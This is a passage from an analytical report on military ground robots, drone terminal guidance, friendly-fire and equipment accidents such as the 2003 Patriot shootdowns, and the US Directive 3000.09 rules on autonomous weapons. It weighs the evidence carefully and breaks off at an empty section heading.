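Any of these rows would produce the same headline, but Ukraine's purchases give a rough idea of which are plausible. By about the middle of 2026, the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 robots and units had completed 66,300 missions, Censor.NET reported in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). That is about one robot contracted for every three completed missions. If all the robots had replaced losses, the loss rate would be about 25% of attempted missions. It was probably well below that, because many robots went to new units, some were for one-way attacks, and some of those contracted may not have been delivered.

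Figures for individual robots are scarce. According to the Lowy Institute, one unit used a single Termit, a tracked carrier, for 18 sorties in a month, totalling 88.5 hours on the move. If each trip carried a 10% chance of loss, only about one robot in seven would last that long. This Termit may have had a safer route than most, or soldiers may have remembered it because it was lucky. Military intelligence's Artan unit reported 4,258 km of driving, 41 tonnes of supplies and 45 rescued soldiers over the summer of 2026, but LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* (2026) notes that the unit did not disclose how many robots it used or how many journeys they made.

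The causes of robot losses are clearer than the rate. A robot platoon commander with the call sign Viter told 24 Kanal that FPV drones were by far the greatest danger. Russian troops also mine the routes and fire on them. Deep craters, broken wheels and lost radio links cause other failures, and some robots need frequent maintenance even when they have not been hit. Kirichenko writes that in late 2025 an armed robot held a position for 45 days, but soldiers serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. Each of those roughly 22 times, either the robot left the position or somebody went to it, so the corps' statement that it held the position "without people" needs qualification.

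Both sides publish enemy losses more readily than their own, but these figures can be just as unreliable. Ukraine announced in November 2026 that it had hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots that year. Vivdych (2026) noticed in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that the country's General Staff had counted only 3,213 since 2022. One total may count hits and the other destroyed machines.

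### Surrendering to machines

In the summer of 2025, NC13, a robotic strike company of the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade, reportedly took a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region using only aerial drones and ground robots. The Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign to surrender, and drones guided them to Ukrainian lines. In April 2026, Zelenskyy described the operation as the first capture of an enemy position by uncrewed machines alone.

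The account comes from the president and the brigade. Military Times cites CNN for the detail about the cardboard sign, and CNN got it from the brigade's commanders. The word "first" needs qualifying, because in December 2024 another Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked near Lyptsi with dozens of drones and robots in place of infantry, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones*. That attack destroyed the Russian positions, but the brigade did not claim to have captured them.

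| Part of the operation | Who controlled it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial drones strike the position | Pilots, by remote control | The brigade and the president |
| Ground robots approach | Drivers, by remote control | The same, plus a reporter's later visit to the unit |
| Russian soldiers surrender | They decided; operators had to see the sign and hold fire | Brigade commanders, through CNN |
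| Drones lead the prisoners away | Pilots | Brigade commanders, through CNN |

A Reuters reporter's visit in September 2026 is the strongest independent evidence of how NC13 works. *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, carried by The Straits Times, describes operators in a command centre using handheld controllers to fire a ground robot's machine gun into a line of trees. The visit supports the claim that people steer the robots and fire their weapons, but it can't confirm what happened a year earlier. The deputy commander, "Bar", claimed only that at least two prisoners had surrendered to the company's ground robots. He added that robots cannot clear a trench or a building as infantry can.

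A surrender is a hard test of human control. Someone has to notice a raised sign through a small camera, understand it, and tell every other operator before the next drone arrives. The robots approaching the position often carry explosives, and a robot cannot search a prisoner or dress his wounds. If the operator loses the video then, the safe course is to stop the attack, but the Russians in the trench cannot tell whether he has stopped it.

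Claims about a later, larger assault grew as they spread. Russian channels published footage of what they said were 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking near Lyman. Reportedly, 18 carried pairs of anti-tank grenade launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. The Russians said they had stopped them all. As of November 6, Defence24 had found no Ukrainian confirmation and could not establish whether infantry or aerial drones had also taken part. 24 Kanal nevertheless reported the attack as the first in history to use only robots, with no Ukrainian infantry and therefore no losses.

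If the reports are accurate, the attack still needed many people. Viter says each armed robot has at least an operator and a gunner. Twenty armed robots and eight carrying charges would need about 48 people at the controls, which is more than an infantry platoon, though they would be in a much safer place.

The word "autonomous" in these stories also needs checking. The Third Army Corps has used heavy drones to drop small explosive robots more than 10 km behind Russian lines, and 24 Kanal writes that the robots then move to their targets autonomously. This may mean only that no soldier went with them. According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026), Reuters reported that many of the uncrewed systems in this offensive used Starshield, a satellite network, so an operator could have driven the robots from far away.

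### The last thousand metres

An FPV pilot often loses the video feed just before impact. As the drone descends, hills and trees come between it and the pilot's antenna, and jamming near the target gets stronger. Ukrainian companies have developed software for this part of the flight, similar to the terminal guidance that the American brigade at Fort Polk had for its drones.

After the pilot locks the software onto an object such as a vehicle, a small computer on the drone finds that object in each new camera frame and steers to keep it in view. The Kyiv Independent compares this tracking to a camera keeping a moving subject in focus. If the radio link fails, the drone keeps flying at the object because the tracking happens on board. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, describes the equipment as an add-on module, sometimes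 just a camera and a chip.

The pilot chooses the object, decides that it is a lawful and worthwhile target, and commits the drone before the link fails. He can presumably still break the lock while the link holds, but once it fails he can't correct a mistake or call off the attack. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, the drone would take 5 to 50 seconds to fly that distance. In 50 seconds a civilian can walk about 70 metres, and a soldier can surrender.

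With target lock, the pilot also judges the target from farther away. In a fully manual attack, the target grows in the picture until impact, so a pilot who sees a red cross or a child in the final seconds can steer the drone away. A pilot who locks on at 1,000 metres and then loses the link has judged the target from a much smaller image.

The best-known hit rates come from Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes its finding that such software raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells this software, claims that one brigade's success rate rose from 20% to 80%, and describes that result as preliminary.

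| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the CSIS study, March 2025 | 10–20% | About 70–80% |
| Drones needed per hit, on average | 5 to 10 | About 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Maker's claim for one brigade, undated | 20% | 80% |

The improvement is probably real, because drones often miss when they lose the link, and the software removes much of that problem. The size of the improvement is less certain. A fair comparison would randomly assign both kinds of drone to the same pilots, for similar targets under similar jamming. If pilots save the better drone for clear shots at vehicles in the open, some of the gain comes from the choice of target. The figures are also more than a year and a half old, and jammers, camouflage and the software have changed since.

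A hit means only that the drone reached the object the pilot selected, which may be the wrong one. If the pilot selects the wrong object 5% of the time, 100 drones with a 20% hit rate will hit 19 correct targets and one wrong one. With an 80% hit rate, they will hit 76 correct targets and four wrong ones. The proportion of wrong hits is the same, but fewer of the people wrongly targeted escape because of a bad link.

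Bondar stresses that people still choose the targets. In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, she rejects the idea that "killer robots" were already in use in Ukraine, at least at that time. The Fourth Law's founder, however, eventually wants full autonomy so that Ukraine can use many more drones at once.

Fibre-optic cable solves the same problem while leaving the pilot in control for the final seconds. Both armies have used drones that unroll a cable behind them. Unless the cable breaks, the pilot can still see the drone's video and turn it away at any point before impact. Where civilians are close, that is a considerable advantage and may justify a shorter range.

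### How far the record carries over

Ukraine's robots work from fixed bases. NC13 has a workshop near the front and a command centre full of screens. One manufacturer, DevDroid, provides technical help around the clock and repairs robots during missions, Viter told 24 Kanal. An army on the move has to carry all this support with it or do without, and the American scouts in the Mojave already had trouble with batteries and heat.

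The offensive near Lyman is evidence that robots can also help an army advance. The Third Army Corps claims to have regained 277 square kilometres there between May and October 2026. Open-source analysts recorded territorial changes, but Reuters could not verify the battlefield accounts. The claimed area is equivalent to a square with sides of about 17 km, taken over five months, whereas one of the battalions at Fort Polk covered that distance in a single manoeuvre. Robots that keep up with a slow advance like the one near Lyman may well fall behind in a faster one.

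Ukrainian crews also benefit from knowing the ground. They drive the same routes repeatedly, learn where the radio signal fades, and can scan a road with a laser before trusting a robot to follow it. A force that has just arrived lacks this knowledge and would probably lose more robots in its first weeks than Ukraine's experience suggests. It should count its losses from those weeks separately instead of relying on Ukraine's totals.

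The value of evacuating a casualty by robot depends largely on the alternatives. Six hours in a capsule is a good outcome for a soldier nobody else can reach, but it could be fatal for one who is bleeding badly and whom a helicopter or armoured ambulance could reach. An army whose enemy has few drones might therefore do better to use robots mainly for supplies.

Ukraine's targeting record is the part of its combat experience that applies least to a crowded city, because civilians have left much of the front, though not all of it. In April 2026 a Third Army Corps robot evacuated a 77-year-old woman who had been trying to leave the combat zone. In a crowded city, nearly everyone a drone sees might be a civilian, and a commander could not use a hit rate from the fields of Donetsk to estimate how often his pilots would choose the wrong person. He would also have to consider who might enter the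 drone's view after the link failed, and whether he could lawfully launch an attack that nobody could cancel.

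## Accidents that harmed or endangered a force's own people

Ukraine's published totals count successes, so they give little information about how machines hurt the soldiers who use them. The most detailed accounts come from accidents that required an investigation. Two of these involved older automated weapons that did not use machine learning, the American Patriot air-defence system and a South African anti-aircraft gun. Engineers wrote the Patriot's rules for recognising a missile, whereas today's target recognition software is trained on data. The accidents are still useful to study because much of what went wrong was due to settings, crew training and where people were standing.

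### A Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot shoots down aircraft and missiles. It has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), who had studied the system as an Army psychologist since the late 1970s, explains the two modes and recounts its history.

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq had just begun descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

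According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating a missile coming straight at them. They sent out an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

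The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could check the encrypted identification signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

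The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not have known that, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment and found that the crew that shot it down had followed existing procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it also examined the rules and found them too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. Examining the rules was more useful because the next crew would have had the same ones.

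### An order that fired a missile

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before the system fired. According to Hawley, they left it in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On April 2, ten days after the first accident, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to radar interference. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's control post, meant only to prepare when he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to his aircraft carrier.

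Standby had become a makeshift approval step. Nothing would have fired without the director's order, so he was formally in the loop, but he did not realise that he was approving an attack. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure. An officer who thinks he is only getting ready to fire can put off asking whether the target is real, a question he would ask if he knew he was about to fire.

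The official account was much less detailed. The published summary found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but it did not explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, because the soldiers had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished either.

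### More control for the operator

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the Patriot's overall performance in the war and called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Switching the system off to protect pilots might have led to more deaths on the ground.

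Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If there were one million, two mistaken shootdowns would mean that the system avoided this error in 99.9998% of sightings. By Hawley's count, though, two of the system's 11 engagements, or about 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Both figures can be correct, but a commander deciding how far to trust the system when it is about to fire needs the 18% figure.

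The board named three shortfalls. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed. The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

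Hawley is less confident in this remedy. People are bad at watching an automated system for hours and then stepping in at the right moment, and in his view a poorly trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice. The Tornado case supports his view, because a crew did decide to fire and still got it wrong. More authority would have helped that crew little without a data link showing them friendly aircraft. Operators probably need both control and independent information.

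The Army added incidents like these to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen the training much. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order more or less ended the Patriot's role in the war, though fortunately Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

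### The gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns were firing north at ground targets from a line, 20 metres apart, at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the gun at the right-hand end jammed and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). He said the repaired gun then swung all the way to the left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

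Lekota said all the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrels and clamps them so they cannot move sideways. The crews therefore had good reason to believe a neighbouring gun could not turn towards them.

Even the number of shots is uncertain.

| Account | Shots fired |
|---|---|
| First press report | Hundreds, until the magazines were empty |
| The minister, four days later | 15 to 20 from one barrel, in an eighth of a second |
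| Trade press, January 2008 | Eight, in two seconds |

Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) gives the first figure, and Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives the last. The minister's version cannot be right as it stands, because fifteen shots in an eighth of a second is 7,200 a minute, and a barrel of this type fires about 550.

A board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to the minister, it found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended inspecting and redesigning the guns, testing them again before the army accepted them back, and training without live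 ammunition.

The police agreed that neither software nor negligence was to blame. Richard Young, an engineer who ran a defence company, disagreed. He told ITWeb just after the accident that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials of an upgrade in the 1990s. The testers had strung a rope between steel poles to stop it swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned against making this gun fully automatic. At first he suspected the software.

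After the board reported, Young argued that the guns had lacked end-stops, physical barriers that stop a gun at the limit of its permitted arc and cut its power. He had not examined the gun, and he was not a neutral witness, because his company had worked on upgrade programmes for the army's air-defence artillery. But he and the board could both be right, since the broken part could have made the gun turn and the lack of end-stops could have let it turn as far as the next crew.

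The mechanical finding also doesn't explain why the gun fired, only why it swung. The crew may have resumed firing just as the gun broke loose, or the repair may have left it in an unsafe state. If ten guns had sheared pins and only one is known to have swung and fired this way, something besides the pin probably contributed.

The full report might settle these points, but the government did not publish it when the inquiry ended. Lindiwe Sisulu, a later defence minister, confirmed that the report was complete and said the head of the armed forces would brief her on it if she asked, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*. An opposition party was still asking whether the gun's fixed safety pins had been in place and whether anyone had been negligent.

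### Drone boats off California

The US Navy's accidents with uncrewed boats in 2025 involved modern autonomous machines and happened close to people. On June 23, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a California harbour when its engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

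The Navy's preliminary investigation found that the unmanned boat had received "an inadvertent command", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The two causes need different remedies, because a better-guarded switch would not stop software from sending commands by itself.

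In a separate test the following month, one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its side at speed, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, and a person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error. The boats' own systems had trouble communicating with the autonomy software that was supposed to control them. This explanation is the best available, but it comes from an anonymous source, the Navy declined to comment, and it does not explain why the second boat failed to avoid the first.

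After the capsizing, the Navy halted the activity for a safety review and said it was adding procedures, but did not describe them. After the collision, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. Neither step shows whether anyone corrected the fault.

The Navy kept using uncrewed boats. Walsh (2026) reports in *The Navy is spending billions to develop a new tool* that in June 2026 one of them picked up the two-man crew of an Army helicopter that Iran had shot down. The rescue is a strong argument for having the boats. It is also a reason to find out where the inadvertent command came from, because an engine that starts by itself could easily kill someone climbing aboard.

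### An explosion in a workshop

In the best-documented recent accident with a small drone, a soldier from the US Army's 3rd Special Forces Group was troubleshooting the drone in a building at the training centre at Fort Polk. He was trying to disconnect its small explosive charge when the charge went off. He suffered a concussion and cuts to his arm and face, and soon returned to duty.

In a March 2026 memo about the accident, a civilian explosives specialist at the base said he suspected static electricity or a stray current from a poorly secured relay, a type of electrical switch, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret Memo Calls Out Pentagon Pete for Drone 'Mishaps'*. Either could send a small current into a detonator without a command. The accident did not involve a decision by software, and better target recognition would not have prevented it.

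The specialist also warned in the memo that the Pentagon was in such a rush to deal with drones that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored". A spokeswoman for Army Special Operations Command replied that this seemed to be the specialist's opinion and was not based in fact, according to CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards*. One accident cannot show that safety is getting worse across the armed forces, but the specialist had more than 20 years of experience. The Pentagon also planned to help produce about 340,000 drones over two years. If the chance of an accident with each drone stayed the same, accidents would increase with the number of drones.

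An explosion killed two Israeli reservists doing a similar job in September 2026. They were moving a fallen explosive drone away from other soldiers and had already switched off its remote control, according to Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026). Switching off the remote control stops an operator from sending commands but does not necessarily make the explosive safe. The cause of this blast is not public.

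### Where newer machines are exposed

In most of these accidents, the victims were not using the machine against an enemy. Technicians had just repaired the South African gun, the uncrewed boat was under tow, the soldier at Fort Polk was disconnecting a charge, and the Israeli reservists were carrying a drone. People get closest to military robots when they repair, load, tow and recover them, though debate about the machines concentrates on the decision to attack. Such work is common with today's ground robots, which often get stuck or lose their link.

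Physical barriers are the best protection at these moments because they work even when software fails or someone misunderstands it. An end-stop would keep a gun from turning too far, whether a pin, a program or a person caused the movement. A ground robot with a machine gun needs the same kind of limit, along with the power switch and safety area that any armed robot needs.

Misidentification is harder to prevent, and machine learning makes it harder to investigate. The British inquiry could examine the Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones, but nobody can read a trained recognition program that way. Investigators would have to run the same version on the same images, then vary the angle, light and background to find what misled it. They could do this only if the army had kept the images and the software, and a one-way attack drone destroys anything stored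 on board.

Aircraft are still at risk from their own side's air defences. In December 2024 an American cruiser shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Small drones make the problem worse because many are too cheap to carry identification equipment and both sides may fly the same models.

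Some newer systems allow less than a minute. A drone that locks onto a vehicle and loses its link may leave its pilot no time to react.

The tactical director's mistake could recur wherever a control does different things in different modes. An operator might press "resume" to make a robot drive on, forgetting that its gun is also set to resume tracking. Designers can reduce the danger by labelling the control with what will happen next, such as "launcher will fire", and by separating the command to prepare from the command to attack. Training alone is a weak defence, because the Patriot crews were trained and the director's order sounded safe.

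### Who has to report an accident

Civil aviation has the best-known system for learning from accidents. Under the international convention that governs it, the country where an airliner crashes must open an investigation whose only purpose is to prevent further accidents. The investigators are supposed to publish their report, within a year if possible. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can also report near misses confidentially to NASA, so that others can learn from them.

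These rules do not cover military aircraft or robots. Armed forces do investigate accidents, sometimes very well, but they decide how much to publish.

| Accident | What became public |
|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A six-page British summary after 14 months, with causes and recommendations |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A summary after more than 20 months, without the reason for the misidentification |
| South African gun, 2007 | The minister's account of the findings |
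| Uncrewed boats, 2025 | A preliminary finding on the capsizing; anonymous sources on the collision |
| Drone charge at Fort Polk | A memo that CBS News obtained |

Some secrecy is reasonable. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot is classified, and an enemy would want to know how to make the system mistake one aircraft for another. In combat, investigators may be unable to reach the wreckage or tell whose drone struck a position. A short list of published accidents is therefore poor evidence that few have happened.

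Cheap drones also fall outside rules designed for expensive equipment. The Army's safety centre told CBS News that it had received no request to investigate the blast at Fort Polk. It investigates when the damage reaches a certain cost or when somebody dies or is permanently injured. Destroying one of the 101st Airborne Division's $750 attack drones would add little towards that cost. The centre might therefore never investigate a charge that explodes in an empty workshop, even though the same fault could kill people in another accident.

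Public databases of AI incidents cannot fill the gap, because they rely largely on press reports. AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* attributes the F/A-18 shootdown to a Navy AI system, though the Patriot belonged to the Army and used no machine learning. It also records that an operator was prompted to fire, whereas Hawley describes an automatic launch. OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), whose description is marked as AI-generated, attributes the boat's capsizing to a software glitch, a cause the Navy has not confirmed.

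Manufacturers have better records but less reason to share them. When Reuters documented failures of Anduril's drones in tests, the company called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said its Altius drone had flown more than 2,000 hours. Anduril is right that tests are supposed to produce failures, but it did not give the results of those flights. Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

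Near misses matter most because similar incidents preceded several of these accidents. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and he warned about the Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incident. The identification equipment had failed in exercises, and the South African gun's pin had failed abroad. An army could require a report whenever a charge explodes unexpectedly, a machine moves without an intended command, or a weapon locks onto a friendly target, regardless of the damage. It would also have to send those reports to every unit and country using the same machine, which the gun's manufacturer did not do.

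## United States rules on approval, testing and supervision

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, killing two British airmen, was following the Army's rules, so it matters who writes such rules and who decides that a weapon is ready. The main US policy on weapons that can select their own targets is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It sorts weapons by who selects the target and requires more senior approval for some than for others, but it does not ban any type of weapon.

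In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3. As of early December, there appeared to be no public report that the Pentagon had either issued the update or missed the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the latest known version, and any changes made since are unknown.

### Who selects the target

| Category in the directive | What the machine can do | What a person does |
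|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Find, track and rank possible targets, then steer a weapon onto one | Selects each target, or a specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Select targets and attack them | Watches, and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage |
| Autonomous | Select targets and attack them | Activates the weapon; need not do anything more |

The first row roughly corresponds to having a human in the loop, and the second to having a human on the loop. The directive treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, so adding a stop button does not move a weapon into the first row.

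A "specific target group" means particular objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, rather than a class, such as a model of tank. An operator who sends a drone against six tanks he can see on his screen has selected the targets, but if he tells it to attack any tank of a certain model it finds, the drone selects the targets.

The drones at Fort Polk and in Ukraine that lock onto a target and fly the last stretch alone count as semi-autonomous because the operator chose the target, even though he can't call off the attack once the link fails. A supervised weapon with a working stop button can therefore face a stricter review than a drone that nobody can recall. The rationale is that homing missiles have worked the same way for decades and someone has at least looked at the target. But the category does not account for a civilian who walks into view after the lock.

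### What every weapon needs

The directive requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to leave the people who command or operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define the phrase. ARI, an advocacy group, criticizes the lack of a definition in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and adds that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

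Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because a crew facing a missile has seconds to act while an officer planning a strike on a building may have days, and one fixed requirement would suit neither. But a standard this flexible gives reviewers little basis for refusing a weapon. It also doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so it falls short of the meaningful human control that campaigners want.

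The rules also require controls to show operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot's tactical director, who ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire, needed that information. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for instructions.

Every weapon needs realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon. It also needs a legal review of whether it is consistent with the law of war and other applicable law. Later software changes require more testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features.

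The directive sets no maximum failure rate. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The Pentagon's head of research is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but without a number nobody can say how much testing is enough. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about ten times as many faultless runs as showing that it is below 10%, so two programme managers could both describe their testing as rigorous after doing very different amounts.

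### Three signatures, twice

Autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Before the military fields the weapon, officials must verify that tests have assessed its reliability under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also check the training, the legal review, and the procedures for detecting when changed conditions might cause failures.

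Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they target only equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- weapons such as jammers that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment.

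A system like the Patriot, when it defends a base against missiles under its crew's supervision, would probably fall under the second exemption. The exemption is understandable, because a base under missile attack needs a weapon that reacts quickly. But a defensive purpose does little to protect people in passing aircraft. Aircraft are equipment too, and the Patriot mistook two friendly ones for missiles.

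The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. This waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review.

It is unclear how often senior officials have reviewed weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. When the group's researchers and other campaigners asked in January 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons. Pentagon officials were still declining to do so that October, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Few weapons may have needed a review, or the Pentagon may have carried out several in secret. Outsiders also can't tell whether reviewers have ever refused a weapon.

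### One robot after a software update

A tracked robot with a camera and a machine gun illustrates the definitions. Its software finds possible targets and waits for a soldier to approve each one. The manufacturer then sends an update that lets the robot fire by itself at any vehicle of a certain type, with no change to its hardware.

| Version | Category | Testing and legal review | Senior approval |
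|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed, carries supplies | Outside the directive | Not under this directive | No |
| Unarmed, sends possible targets to a mortar crew | Probably outside the directive | Not clearly under this directive | No |
| Armed, waits for a soldier to approve each target | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No, but officials must record why it is exempt |
| Armed, fires by itself at a type of vehicle | Autonomous, even with a supervisor | Yes, again | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |
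| Armed, fires by itself only at drones attacking it, with a supervisor | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, again | No |

The update moves the robot from the third row to the fourth. A type of vehicle is a class of targets, so the soldier no longer selects what the robot attacks. The robot would need the review even with the new function switched off, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no autonomous mode. That limit is sensible because an outnumbered soldier will probably switch the function on.

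The approval process could fail if nobody recognises what an update does. The military service that owns the robot must submit the update for approval, and a Pentagon working group will advise on whether a review is needed, but only on request. An update described as "improved target handling" might be treated as maintenance and not reviewed. Human Rights Watch asked for more clarity about who decides that a review is necessary.

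The timing of approval leaves another gap, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and a smaller programme enters formal development only after an early design review. Soldiers could therefore exercise beside an experimental version of the fourth robot before senior officials had approved it at all, even though people are often close to a robot in exercises.

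The fifth robot is easy to justify, since a supply vehicle under drone attack can't wait for an operator to notice each drone. But a friendly squad may fly the same model of drone as the enemy, so the robot could shoot at the wrong one. Bullets fired at a low drone could also hit someone when they come down. Neither risk triggers a senior review, so the service would have to find both in its own tests.

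### The mule that only reports

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, whether a person steers them or not. An unarmed mule that sends a target's position to a mortar crew therefore seems to fall outside it.

The directive could still be read to cover the mule. It applies to weapon systems that use autonomy to point out possible targets to operators, and the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include equipment that supports the weapon. If officials treated the mule, the network and the mortar as one system, the mule's recognition software would need testing as part of it. If they bought the three separately, as armies usually do, they could review the mortar without ever examining the software that supplies its targets.

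CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating this chain of software, from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right, which would mean changing the definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over completely rewriting them. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine this would be a "big change".

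CSIS has the better argument about the mule, because a false label can get the wrong people killed whether the gun is on the same robot or two kilometres away. Extending the rules to every planning tool would be harder to justify, because officials could spend their time reviewing software that schedules fuel deliveries. The rules could reasonably cover any software whose output can become a target without someone independently finding that target again.

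### Ninety days to rewrite a directive

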